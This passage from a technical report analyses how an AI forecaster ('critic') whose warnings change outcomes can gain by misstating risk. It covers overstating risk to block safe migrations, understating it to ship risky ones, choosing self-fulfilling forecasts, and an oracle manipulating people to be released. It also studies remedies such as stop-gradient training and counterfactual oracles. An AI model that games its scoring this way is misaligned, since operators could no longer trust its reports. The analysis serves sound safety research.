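or the nearer end of the scale if this falls outside it. For a true risk of 0.20 and a drift of 0.25, the critic states 0.05. The risk then becomes 0.1625, so the critic has understated it by more than 11 points. Both of the Brier bounds hold exactly in this case.

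Chan then lets the operator audit the critic and fine it for misreporting. The chance of catching it rises with the square of the distance between *r* and *p*. If the expected fine is (*A*/2)(*r* − *p*)², the denominator in the formula becomes *A* + 2 − 4*d*. In the example, the critic's report rises from 0.05 to 0.15 when *A* is 2, and to 0.19 when *A* is 14. Under a strictly proper rule, no finite fine makes honesty optimal unless the risk is 0, one half or 1, because the expected fine for a tiny misstatement is smaller than the benefit.

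In Chan's second model, called reversion, extreme forecasts pull the risk towards one half. If a pollster says that a candidate is nearly certain to win, some of the candidate's supporters may stay at home. The critic then overstates low risks and understates high ones, the reverse of its errors under drift. In the numerical tests under reversion, the Brier and spherical scores kept reports closer to the true risk than the logarithmic score did, but under drift no rule was always best. An operator who doesn't know how people respond to the critic therefore can't tell which of these rules will produce the smallest error.

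Honesty can also mean different things in the two models. Chan counts any report other than *p* as manipulation. Under drift, *p* is also the fixed point, but under reversion it usually is not, because a critic that states an existing risk of 20% raises it to about 31%. Chan accepts that "manipulation" is unclear when every possible forecast changes the risk.

The proposed remedy is for the operator to stop scoring the outcome, pay the critic a fixed amount, and keep the audits. The report then changes the critic's expected payoff only through the fine, and the expected fine is lowest when the critic states *p*. For human experts, this resembles a salary with a penalty for misconduct, but Chan doubts it would work for algorithms because it is unclear how to fine one.

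A developer can subtract a penalty from the reward, at least during training. Building the audit is harder, because it must be more likely to catch a report the further that report is from *p*. Chan acknowledges that this assumes some knowledge of *p*, and that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one. An operator who could estimate the risk that well would need a critic less. With a constant reward, the critic's only reason to study the plan is to avoid the penalty. If the auditor is another model or a human reviewer, the critic has an incentive to predict the auditor's opinion.

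### Critics with real influence

The bounds guarantee accurate reports only from a critic whose warnings have little effect, and few operators would want such a critic. Under the Brier score, the operator can be sure that a stated risk of 30% is within two percentage points of the true risk only if the slope is at most 0.1, meaning that raising the stated risk by ten points changes the true risk by no more than one point.

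The error may still be manageable when an operator takes precautions gradually. For a falling straight-line response, the error is at most 6.7 points, similar to the calibration errors of 4 to 11 points that Turtel and colleagues measured in models forecasting news events. Such an operator may gain more from a better-informed critic than from an unusual scoring rule.

Suppose the operator ships or holds each migration based on its stated risk, holding those at 10% or more, and a held migration can't lose data. The response function jumps at 10%, so its slope has no limit and the bounds do not apply. If the critic states exactly 10%, the migration is held and the Brier loss is certain to be 0.01. If it honestly states a lower risk *p*, the migration goes ahead and the expected loss is *p*(1 − *p*), which exceeds 0.01 once *p* is above about 1%. A critic that minimizes its expected loss therefore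 stops migrations with risks between about 1% and 10%, which the operator would have wanted to ship. The table compares three rules.

| Scoring rule | True risk above which the critic states 10% |
|---|---|
| Brier | 1.0% |
| Logarithmic | 2.2% |
| Reversed exponential, *K* = 51 | 6.5% |

The exponential rule leads to fewer needless holds, although Theorem 5 does not cover this case. The operator also has to choose the right version of the rule. Under the original version, which favours high risks, a critic that estimates the risk at 30% scores best by reporting just under 10%, so the company goes ahead with the migration.

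Hiding the threshold from the critic does not restore a useful bound. When the critic is unsure how the operator will react, Oesterheld and colleagues take *f* to be the average over the operator's possible reactions, which can smooth out the jump. Suppose the critic knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 5% and 15%. For a plan with a 30% risk, *f* then falls from 30% to 0 over that range, a slope of −3. At a report just under 15%, the Brier bound allows an error of more than 100 percentage points. The critic scores best by reporting 15%, which stops the migration wherever the threshold is.

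## Whether a trained critic exploits its influence, and training that ignores it

The errors in the last two sections arise when a critic chooses the report with the highest expected score, taking into account how the report itself changes the risk. Training on a proper score does not necessarily produce such a critic. If a developer trains a critic on migrations that have already finished, its forecasts cannot change the outcomes, so training never rewards trying to influence them.

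### How a critic could come to use its influence

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists four ways this could happen even if developers never intend to train a model on the effects of its predictions. One is internal search, in which the model compares possible forecasts by the score it expects from each, either because developers built it to do so or because it learned to. In the example with gradual precautions, such a critic would predict how the operator reacts to warnings of 29.4% and 33.7%, and would state 33.7% because the expected Brier loss is lower. It would need to predict operators' reactions well, but would not need training on live migrations.

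Selecting between models can have the same effect. Hudson mentions economic competition and population-based training, in which developers train many models and keep copies of the best. An operator who tried many critics over thousands of migrations and kept the one with the lowest Brier loss would tend to keep one that overstated moderate risks, even if no developer had trained it to.

A critic could also behave differently in deployment than it did in training on historical data. On past migrations, a critic that reports its actual estimate and a critic that reports whatever scores best give the same numbers, so the developer cannot tell from this data which one it has built. The two differ only when the critic takes into account that an operator will act on its answer. Finally, developers may build powerful models by some process other than gradient updates, and arguments about what gradient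 updates reinforce would not apply to those models.

### Evidence from small learners

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the selection route. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it were absent. In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each averaging 0, so 0 is the best prediction for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this.

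Adding population-based training changed the result. At regular intervals, this method replaced the worst-scoring 20% of learners with copies of high-scoring ones. With large populations, the learners often gave up accuracy on the second number to make the first predictable, even though the loss function was the same.

In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a point, and the researchers trained the learners to maximise only the current reward. Population-based training again produced cooperation. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, also produced it in three of five runs, without any selection among learners. A Q-learner tends to repeat its last move, so it often cooperated again just as the reward for its previous cooperation arrived, and the algorithm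 credited that reward to the current move.

The researchers also simulated a news service. Population-based training made its recommendations more accurate but also made users' interests change faster and further. This extra change occurred only with learners whose accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that weak learners could not find a way to exploit their influence on users.

As a remedy, the researchers rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited the next. This mostly worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation. Rotation would not help with a critic, because the operator scores each warning on the same outcome that the warning changes.

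None of these learners was a language model, so the experiments do not show whether a current language model would steer outcomes to make its predictions come true. The forecasting experiments described earlier do not show this either, because the predicted events were over before training began.

### Treating the outcome as fixed

Developers can try to train a critic so that its effect on the outcome earns it nothing. In the notation used earlier, the expected score changes with the report *r* at the rate

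*G*″(*r*)(*f*(*r*) − *r*) + *f*′(*r*)*G*′(*r*)

The first term moves the report towards the true risk. The second is the gain from changing the risk, and it is why the best report is almost never a fixed point. Stop-gradient training drops the second term. The developer would use a machine-learning software operation that passes on the value of *f*(*r*) but treats it as a constant when calculating slopes. Under the Brier score, this leaves 2(*f*(*r*) − *r*), which is zero only at a fixed point.

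The developer can do this without knowing *f*. After the critic states *r* and the operator reacts, the outcome is *y*. With *y* held constant, the slope of the Brier score with respect to *r* is 2(*y* − *r*). On average this equals 2(*f*(*r*) − *r*), so the simplest way of training on live outcomes already ignores the critic's influence.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Treutlein and Hudson also describe what might happen inside a model. One part chooses the prediction that best fits the model's beliefs, while another adjusts the beliefs to the prediction. The two parts are in equilibrium only at a fixed point, where the prediction is performatively stable. If the first part accounts for the adjustment, the model outputs the performatively optimal prediction instead.

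Repeated retraining shows how a critic can reach the fixed point. Suppose the developer first trains it on migrations from before the critic existed, 40% of which lost data. It states 0.400, the operator takes precautions, and 25.6% of the next large batch lose data. After retraining on that batch it states 0.256, the operator relaxes, and the rate rises to 30.8%. With the response function *f*(*r*) = 0.4 − 0.36*r*, the stated risks are

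0.400, 0.256, 0.308, 0.289, 0.296, …

and they converge on 0.294. Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 0.36, the steepness of the operator's response.

The method fails if the risk falls too steeply as the stated risk rises. Suppose the risk is 60% without a warning and falls by 1.5 points for each point of stated risk, down to a minimum of zero. The fixed point is 24%. A critic that states 60% prompts so many precautions that no data go missing, so after retraining it states 0%. The operator then takes no precautions, 60% of migrations lose data, and retraining returns the critic to 60%.

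Smaller updates can prevent this. If each round moved the stated risk only a tenth of the way towards the latest loss rate, it would settle at 24%. Treutlein and Hudson prove that small enough steps converge to a fixed point if they start close enough to it and the slope of *f* there is below 1. Any falling response meets the slope condition if it has no jump or corner at the fixed point. For three or more outcomes, the proof by Oesterheld and colleagues also requires a limit on the critic's influence.

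No step size creates a fixed point where none exists. In the earlier example, the operator makes a backup when the critic's stated risk is 10% or more, and the backup cuts the actual risk from 30% to 2%. With full retraining, the stated risk alternates between 30% and 2%. With small steps, it hovers around 10%, and whether a migration gets a backup depends on which side of the threshold the stated risk is on at the time.

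### Training methods that bring the influence back

Oesterheld and colleagues warn that some common training methods restore the missing term. Policy gradients, for instance, make a sampled forecast more likely if it scored well, even if it did so by changing the risk. Q-learning on the scores of sampled forecasts has the same problem. A search over training settings can have the same effect if developers keep the settings that led to the best scores on live outcomes.

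Most of the language-model experiments used GRPO, which is a policy-gradient method. GRPO did no harm in those experiments because all the forecasts sampled for a question were scored against the same past outcome. But a developer without records of real migrations might simulate an operator who reacts to each sampled forecast separately, giving each its own outcome. Forecasts near 33.7% would then score best on average, and training would reinforce them.

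A critic would learn very slowly from real migrations to shade its forecasts. Stating 33.7% instead of 29.4% lowers the expected Brier loss by only 0.0032, and single losses vary so much that it would take about 22,000 migrations at each figure for this difference to reach two standard errors. The critic would learn much more easily to push a forecast across a threshold. If precautions at a stated risk of 20% cut the risk from 15% to 5%, about 100 migrations at a stated 15% and 100 at 20% would show that exaggerating lowers the expected loss. A critic that searches over its possible reports would not need such data in either case.

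Oesterheld and colleagues mention one possible fix, decoupled approval, which samples one action to carry out and separately samples another to judge. A developer could sample several forecasts, show the operator one, and score only the others against the outcome. The scored forecasts would not have influenced that outcome, so training would again push them towards a fixed point.

### Which fixed point training reaches

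Stop-gradient training removes the incentive to prefer one fixed point to another, but the one it reaches may still be bad. In the bank-run example, predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. Repeated retraining ends at 10% if it starts just below 60%, and at 90% if it starts just above. A small difference in the first model would therefore determine whether the bank is likely to survive.

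Treutlein and Hudson accept that merely finding a fixed point could do damage. They think oracles (AI systems that only answer questions) are safest when they predict things they cannot influence. Among oracles that can influence what they predict, they prefer those with a stop-gradient, because these report their beliefs and do not choose a fixed point to serve a goal.

### Regret and small traders

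An operator could also judge a critic by its regret, the amount by which the best available adviser would have outscored it. In Treutlein and Hudson's version, the adviser knows the true risk that follows each of the critic's statements, but not the outcome. Both are scored on the outcomes that followed the critic's statements. Under some continuity and boundedness conditions, average regret shrinks to zero exactly when the average gap between stated and true risk does. The predictions don't have to converge and can keep switching between fixed points.

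A critic that always states 33.7% has an average regret of 0.0034 per migration, because the true risk is 27.9% each time. A critic that states 29.4% has no regret, although its Brier loss is higher. This result depends on how regret is defined. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this definition with an earlier one that uses the outcomes the adviser's statements would have produced. Under that definition, the honest critic has a regret of 0.0032 and only the performatively optimal critic has none.

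A critic also has less reason to misstate the risk if its forecast is a small part of what the operator reads. Treutlein and Hudson model a prediction market whose forecast is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts. The influence bound from the previous section then shrinks in proportion to each trader's weight *w*. For a trader who states *r*, it is

*w* × |*f*′| × |*G*′(*r*)| / *G*″(*r*)

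with the slope of *f* taken at the market's forecast. If twenty equally weighted critics forecast the migration and each maximises its own Brier score, they all state 29.7% in equilibrium and the true risk is 29.3%. A single critic's error was about six percentage points.

The theorem assumes that all traders know the response function, and it does not prove that an equilibrium exists. A trader with a large weight can also still distort the market forecast. The small traders still predict the true risk well in that case, but their forecasts would gain influence if operators started reading them instead. A company would not get the benefit by running twenty copies of one model and training them on their total score, because together the copies would have the influence of a single critic.

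### Scoring only the warnings that nobody reads

Another approach keeps the ordinary scoring rule but applies it only to answers that had no chance to influence the outcome. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worried that a very capable oracle might manipulate people into releasing it. Their counterfactual oracle gives an answer, and a random draw then determines whether anyone sees it. Usually the system switches the oracle off with a reward of 0 before people read the answer. Occasionally it hides the answer, which is called an erasure, then waits for the event and scores the answer under a proper rule.

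Only hidden answers are scored, and a hidden answer cannot influence anyone, so the scoring rule is proper again. The oracle does best by stating the expected outcome given that nobody reads its answer, which is 0.40 in the migration example.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company earned 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on those people read. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, publishing a forecast of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. Only a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

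The counterfactual answer has an advantage over the fixed point for an operator deciding whether to take precautions. It separates the two plans described earlier that share a fixed point of 29.4%, because a counterfactual critic gives 40% for the one that precautions would make safer. It still does not show how much a backup would help. The 40% would also mislead an insurer who wanted to know the company's actual chance of losing data, because the risk falls to 25.6% once the operator acts on the prediction.

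Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because someone who has read an answer is no longer in a world where nobody reads it, so the answer describes the wrong world. But if the answer is a warning, the operator may need to know what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) similarly argues that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them.

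In the example, each unread warning leaves the risk of data loss at 40% when the operator could have reduced it to 25.6%. Checking that the true figure is 40% and not 30%, with a margin of two standard errors, takes about 96 unread claims, which would lead to about 14 extra data losses. If the operator hid one warning in twenty, collecting 96 claims would take more than 1,900 migrations. Hiding fewer would slow the learning without reducing the expected data losses per scored claim. Restricting the method to minor migrations would limit the damage, but a critic that could tell minor migrations from serious ones would have no reward for accuracy on the serious ones.

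The operator must also avoid replacing a hidden warning. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that nobody should ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle could anticipate this and predict what would happen after people read the second answer. Similarly, if the head of infrastructure orders extra checks because a warning is missing, the critic will learn to predict the risk with those checks in place.

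Records from before the company had a critic provide unread cases without withholding any answers, although the plans in them may not resemble current ones. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* suggests another way to avoid withholding answers. In its design, answers are erased only in the imagined world in which the oracle plans, so people can read every real answer, but the answers are only as good as the model of that world.

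### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a powerful system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own. The paper concedes that a system maximising its long-term accuracy might do so by making the world more predictable. Even a system that only tried to predict correctly could in effect choose freely among self-fulfilling prophecies.

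*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called consequence-invariant training, in which every update depends only on a fixed dataset and the prior assumptions. Developers may not reward the predictor for the effects of its published answers. They also may not choose between saved versions by their accuracy after deployment, which rules out the kind of selection that Krueger and colleagues tested. Later outcomes can enter a larger dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations.

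The predictor estimates the risk separately for each number the system might announce, without looking for a fixed point. In the migration example, announcing 20%, 30% or 40% would lead to risks of 32.8%, 29.2% and 25.6%. A separate program, the scaffold, then chooses the announcement by explicit criteria that people can audit. For the migration, it would announce 29.4%. In the bank-run example, it could choose 10% over 90% because 10% is safer.

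If no number would be accurate once announced, the scaffold can announce one that roughly minimises the gap between the stated and predicted risk. For the operator who makes a backup at 10%, that number is 10%, and the risk is then 2%. A critic maximising its Brier score would also state 10%, so the audited procedure does not remove the overstatement in this case.

The proposal is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues specify, for example, what the preparation of the training data must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, under assumptions they defend with informal arguments. It covers harms that require large or coordinated errors, but not mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A wrong estimate of how one operator reacts to warnings could be such a mistake. *AI Safety* (2026),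 which uses deploying a software patch as an example, recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls.

Heitzig wants to remove the choice between fixed points, since a capable system might learn to exploit any rule for choosing. The oracle would report a set of probabilities instead of one. This would be the smallest set that contains exactly the risks that could follow if people acted on the whole answer, on any part of it or on no answer. For simple questions, Heitzig suggests extending the set to an interval.

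Suppose an operator who receives a range acts on some figure within it. If the critic gives no answer, the risk of data loss is 40%. If the operator acts on a figure of 40%, the risk falls to 25.6%, and if the operator acts on any figure between 25.6% and 40%, the risk also stays between them. The critic would therefore report 25.6% to 40%. Heitzig notes that proper scoring rules are hard to design for such answers. The range is also too wide to help the operator much in deciding whether to pay for a backup, because it covers both doing nothing and taking every precaution that a 40% warning would prompt.

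## Scoring conditional claims when only one decision is carried out

A single stated risk has to cover whatever the operator does after reading it, which is why it can make itself false. The operator can instead ask for conditional claims, one for each decision it could take. For the migration that a full backup would make safer, the critic might state these:

| Decision | Stated risk of data loss within 30 days |
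|---|---|
| Ship the plan as written | 30% |
| Alter the plan by taking a full backup first | 2% |
| Hold the migration | 0% |

In the earlier example, the operator made a backup at any stated risk of 10% or more, and no single number was accurate. The three numbers in the table can all be accurate, whatever the operator does next. They also show how much the backup would help, which neither a fixed point nor Heitzig's range of risks did.

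Boeken and colleagues point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as an existing example of conditional forecasting, because it predicts temperatures separately for several air-pollution scenarios. In their Covid-19 example, a forecaster can say that infections will be high without social distancing and low with it, and this forecast stays true after the government acts on it.

### When the warning acts only through the decision

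Conditional claims stay accurate if, for a given decision, the risk is the same whatever the critic has said:

P(data loss | decision, claims) = P(data loss | decision)

Boeken and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) call such a risk forecast-invariant. Their Theorem 1 starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows show what can affect what. If only the diagram is known, an accurate set of conditional claims is certain to exist exactly when the decision *d*-separates the claims from the outcome, meaning that the diagram shows no remaining connection between them once the decision is fixed.

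A conditional claim can still change its own outcome if the people doing the work see it. Suppose the operator ships version 3 unchanged, but the engineers have read the critic's claims. A warning of 30% makes them careful enough to cut the risk to 20%, while a warning of 20% leaves it at 25%. The risk of shipping version 3 unchanged then depends on the critic's prediction, which is the same defect an unconditional claim has. The operator can either treat the extra care as part of the decision, with separate claims for shipping and for shipping with double checks, or withhold the claims from the engineers.

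A hidden cause of both the decision and the outcome creates a similar problem. Suppose a migration has a 10% risk of losing data when the company's most experienced engineer is available and a 30% risk when she is away. She is available half the time, and the operator knows her calendar but the critic does not. If the critic states a risk of 15% or less, the operator ships whether or not she is available, and 20% of shipped migrations lose data. If the critic states a higher risk, the operator ships only when she is available, and 10% of shipped migrations lose data. No single estimate of the risk of shipping is therefore accurate, even though the critic's warning affects the outcome only through the decision. The remedy is again to refine the condition, so that the critic makes one claim about shipping when the engineer is available and another about shipping when she is away.

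Where the condition fails, accurate claims are no longer guaranteed to exist, but they may still exist by luck, like the fixed point in the example with gradual precautions. Boeken and colleagues concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice, which seems right for a critic whose warnings circulate inside a company. Their theory also assumes a list of separate decisions, so an operator that can take any amount of precaution has to choose a few levels first.

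### Claims that nobody tests

Only one of the claims in the table above can be checked against an outcome. If the operator takes the backup, nobody learns what would have happened without it.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 how this corrupts the critic's incentives. In their example, which Hudson retells, an operator chooses between two plans and takes the one with the higher stated chance of success. The true chances are 0.5 and 0.25. If the critic states both honestly, the operator takes the first plan, and the critic expects a logarithmic score of ln 0.5 = −0.693. If the critic states 0.2 for the first plan and an honest 0.25 for the second, the operator takes the second, and the expected score rises to

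0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562

The critic scores higher because the worse plan's outcome is easier to predict. The false 0.2 doesn't lower its score, since nobody carries out the first plan. Boeken and colleagues repeat the calculation with the Brier score, which rises from −0.25 to about −0.19. The critic's record then contains one accurate claim, and the operator has halved its chance of success with no sign of a mistake.

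Othman and Sandholm also proved a limit on symmetric scoring rules, which stay the same when the decisions and outcomes are relabelled. If the operator always takes the decision that looks best, no symmetric rule for a single critic can guarantee both that this decision is the best one and that the critic's forecast for it is accurate. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both symmetric, so switching from one to the other does not help. Hudson explains that people want symmetry because it spares the operator from ranking every possible outcome before asking for a forecast.

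### Shipping or holding a migration

In an example invented for this report, an operator ships a migration if the critic's stated risk is 0.30 or less and holds it otherwise. Holding the migration leaves the claim about shipping untested, so the operator voids the claim and gives the critic a score of zero. If the migration ships, the critic receives the ordinary Brier score.

Suppose the true risk is 0.10, which the operator would readily accept. An honest critic states 0.10 and has an expected Brier score of −0.09. If it states 0.40 instead, the operator holds the migration and the claim is voided with a score of 0. Zero is the best possible Brier score, so voiding a claim scores it as a perfect forecast. The same holds for every risk above zero, so a critic that maximizes its score will stop every migration that carries any risk.

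The operator might try to make shipping worthwhile for the critic by adding a bonus of 0.25, the Brier loss of a critic that always predicts 50%. A shipped migration then scores 0.25 minus the loss, so a critic that honestly reports a true risk of 0.10 has an expected score of 0.16. Suppose instead that the true risk is 0.35. If the critic reports 0.35, the company holds the migration and the critic scores 0. If it reports 0.30, the company ships, and the expected loss is 0.05² + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.23. The critic therefore gains 0.02 in expectation by understating the risk, and the company ships a plan that the operator would have wanted to stop.

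For any true risk *p*, stating 0.30 gives an expected loss of 0.09 + 0.4*p*, so the critic's choice depends on the size of the bonus.

| Score for a shipped migration | Migrations that a score-maximizing critic lets through |
|---|---|
| Minus the Brier loss | Only those with no risk |
| 0.10 minus the loss | True risk below 11.3% |
| 0.21 minus the loss | True risk up to 30% |
| 0.25 minus the loss | True risk up to 40% |

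A bonus of 0.21 gives the operator what it wants because it equals the expected loss of an honest critic exactly at the operator's 30% threshold (0.3 × 0.7). The rule does not contradict Othman and Sandholm because it is not symmetric. It treats holding differently from shipping, and the size of the bonus reflects how much risk the operator accepts. An operator with a threshold of 10% would need a bonus of 0.09.

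Even with the right bonus, the operator learns little about the migrations it holds. The critic scores zero for any stated risk above 0.30, so it has no incentive to distinguish a plan with a 35% risk from one with a 90% risk, though the operator may want to know which plans a few repairs could make safe enough to run. The operator also can't check the calibration of these claims later, because it has no outcomes for the migrations it held.

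### No ordinary rule works for every operator

In Othman and Sandholm's example, the critic misreported its prediction only for the plan that the operator dropped. The critic that stated 0.30 for a true risk of 0.35 misstated the risk of a plan that the company then carried out. Boeken and colleagues prove that this worse failure is possible under almost any ordinary scoring rule, meaning one that scores only the claim about the chosen decision against the outcome.

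Their Theorem 2 applies to any scoring rule under which some inaccurate claim about a predictable event scores better, on average, than an accurate claim about a less predictable one. The Brier and logarithmic scores both meet this condition. For any such rule, there is a way of turning claims into decisions under which the critic does best by misstating a risk that the operator can observe, even though every risk is forecast-invariant. The proof constructs an operator who favours the predictable decision only when the critic's claim about it is wrong in one particular way.

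They give an example in which the first plan again has a 0.5 chance of success and the second has 0.25. The operator takes the second plan only if the critic gives the first plan at most 0.4 and the second at least 0.4. If the critic reports the true chances, the operator takes the first plan and the critic's expected Brier score is −0.25. If the critic reports 0.4 for both, the operator takes the second plan and the expected score rises to −0.21, even though both reports are false.

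A critic can still gain by being dishonest when the operator occasionally decides at random. In a further example, the operator ignores the claims a third of the time and in those cases picks either plan with equal probability. The honest critic's expected score is then about −0.240, compared with about −0.218 for the dishonest critic.

Few companies would choose a decision rule like this. But because of the theorem, an operator that does not know how its organisation turns warnings into decisions cannot assume that a standard scoring formula will keep the critic honest. An operator that commits to a known decision rule can adjust the score to fit that rule, as with the bonus of 0.21 for the 30% threshold.

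### Taking decisions at random

Choosing the decision at random restores honesty if the operator also adjusts the score for it. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) proposes that the operator read the claims, give each decision a probability, and draw one at random. The operator then divides the critic's ordinary score by the probability of the decision drawn, which statisticians call inverse-probability weighting. If that probability was 2%, the score is multiplied by 50.

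The weight keeps the critic's influence over the decision from affecting its expected score. If the operator ships with probability *d*, the claim about shipping is scored with probability *d* and given weight 1/*d*, so its expected contribution is the same whatever *d* is. Suppose the operator ships 98% of migrations with a stated risk of 0.30 or less and 2% of the others. A critic that believes the risk is 0.10 and says so has an expected score of −0.09. If it raises a false alarm by stating 0.40, the operator ships only 2% of the time, but each migration it ships has a weight of 50. The expected score is then −(0.3² + 0.09) = −0.18, the same as if the operator shipped every time.

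Chen and colleagues also prove that strict incentives for honesty require every decision to keep some chance of happening, whatever the critics say. If two critics disagree only about a decision that has no chance of happening, any given set of claims earns both the same expected score, so no rule can make each strictly prefer its own honest claims.

This condition is hard for an operator to meet. Out of 1,000 migrations to which the critic honestly gives a 40% chance of data loss, the company would ship 20 to keep the critic honest about the rest, and could expect eight of those to lose data. Hudson doubts that people can commit to taking sufficiently bad actions at random. If the draw selects "ship" and the head of infrastructure refuses, the true probability of shipping was zero and the weight was wrong. A critic that expects the refusal can go back to raising false alarms. Hudson adds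 that decision makers may not know the exact probabilities with which they act. Boeken and colleagues note that an unbiased estimate of how these probabilities affect the score would be enough, but say it is unclear whether one exists.

The operator can make the dangerous decisions rarer, but Chen and colleagues show that the most it could have to pay then grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. The scores also become very noisy. If the operator ships a migration with probability 2%, a correct claim of 40% gets a weighted Brier score of 0 in 98 cases out of 100, and otherwise −8 or −18. The operator would need about 340 times as many migrations to measure the critic's average score as precisely as if it shipped them all. Hudson points out that in machine learning, arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large training sets.

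Random decisions also help in training a critic. When a developer retrains a critic on single forecasts, the operator reacts to each new forecast and the true risk changes again. Boeken and colleagues prove that conditional claims stop changing after one round of retraining, given enough data, a flexible enough model, forecast-invariance and some chance of every decision. Without that chance, an early mistake can last indefinitely. If a critic puts the risk of a harmless class of migrations at 60%, the operator will hold every one of them, and no data will arrive to correct the critic.

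Chen and colleagues designed their method for decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. In such a market, experts forecast the results of each possible decision, each revising the forecasts left by the last, and the operator then decides. The operator pays each expert for improving the forecast, and in Hanson's version voids all forecasts about decisions not taken. Suppose the operator is a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A 60% and developer B 80%, and an expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports these figures, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, having improved only the forecast about A. If the expert raises A to 70% but also lowers B below 70%, the manager hires A and pays the expert for improving the forecast about A.

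Inverse-probability weights remove this incentive for each revision taken on its own, but an expert who forecasts more than once may still mislead the others early and profit from their mistakes later. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) shows how experts could trade securities instead of submitting probabilities. Their expected payoffs would be the same, though the spread of actual payoffs might differ. The scoring can also train software. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulated agents that had different information and repeatedly had to choose among options. The agents learned to solve the problem using the scores.

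### Paying the critic a share of the result

An operator can avoid carrying out dangerous plans if it pays the critic according to how good the outcome is. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer analyse a firm that asks an expert for a recommendation and a forecast, follows the recommendation, and pays the expert after seeing the result. The simplest payment that works is a fixed share of the firm's gain or loss, because it gives the expert the same interests as the firm.

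Suppose a successful migration is worth 3 units to the company, one that loses data costs it 7, and holding is worth 0. Shipping at a data-loss risk of *p* is then worth 3 − 10*p* on average, which is positive when *p* is below 0.30. A critic with a 4% share expects 0.08 from shipping at a true risk of 0.10 and −0.02 at a true risk of 0.35, so it does better if the company ships the first plan and holds the second. But it has no incentive to state 0.10 exactly, because a claim of 0.05 or 0.20 would also get the first plan shipped and earn the critic the same amount.

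Oesterheld and Conitzer make the critic's payment depend on its exact number by selling it further shares at a rising price. The critic buys until the next share costs more than it expects the share to pay, so its purchases reveal how much it thinks the project is worth. The 0.21 bonus in the ship-or-hold case is a scheme of this kind. A critic that states 0.10 in effect holds an 8% share, for which it has paid 0.04. It gets 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20 if the migration succeeds and −0.56 − 0.04 = −0.60 if data go missing. These payments equal 0.21 minus the Brier loss.

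The share scheme also works where that bonus would fail. Suppose the operator can take a full backup, which costs 1 unit and leaves a risk of 2%. The altered plan is then worth 1.8 on average. If the original plan has a risk of 10%, it is worth 2, so the company should ship the original. If the operator gives 0.21 minus the Brier loss for either plan, an honest critic earns 0.190 on average from the altered plan and only 0.12 from the original, so it does best by exaggerating the original's risk until the operator pays for the backup. If the operator instead sells shares on the schedule above, which takes the cost of the backup into account, the critic earns 0.104 on average from the altered plan and 0.12 from the original, so it no longer benefits from exaggerating.

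Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scoring rule with good incentives can reveal only the expected value of the recommended decision. For a yes-or-no event, the probability can be calculated from that expected value if the value of each outcome is known. With three outcomes, such as no loss, temporary loss and permanent loss, very different forecasts can have the same expected value, and the rule cannot give the critic a strict incentive to report the true one. Any extra reward for accuracy would give the critic a reason to favour decisions with predictable outcomes. In their example, the best decision leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, and another decision leads to a bad outcome for certain. An expert rewarded by the Brier score would always recommend the decision with the certain bad outcome.

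There is a way around this limit if the operator knows that its options differ clearly in value. In Theorem 4, Boeken and colleagues put the operator's utility (a number for how good each result is) and an ordinary proper score on scales from 0 to 1. They suppose that the expected utilities of any two decisions differ by more than some amount Δ. The operator then pays the critic

utility + Δ × proper score

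The second term is too small to make a worse decision attractive, but it makes honesty about the chosen decision strictly best. In Othman and Sandholm's example, let success have a utility of 1 and failure 0, so the two plans differ by 0.25 in expected utility. With a weight of 0.2 on the Brier score, the honest critic's expected score is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. If the critic instead understates the better plan's chance of success so that the worse plan is chosen, its expected score is 0.25 − 0.0375 = 0.2125.

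But the operator has to know Δ before it receives the forecast. If a migration has a risk of 29%, shipping and holding differ by 0.1 unit on a scale from −7 to 3, so the proper score can be weighted by at most 0.01. Misstating the risk by ten points would then lower the critic's expected score by only 0.0001. The incentive for accuracy is therefore weakest in close decisions, where an accurate forecast would be most useful.

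Rewarding the critic by utility also requires the operator to say what it values. Hudson says this is often difficult, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes the operator's values or its ability to report them honestly. A rough figure in money may be enough for data loss in a company database, but a slow loss of customers' trust is much harder to quantify. If the reward formula omits trust, the critic will help the company towards plans that damage it.

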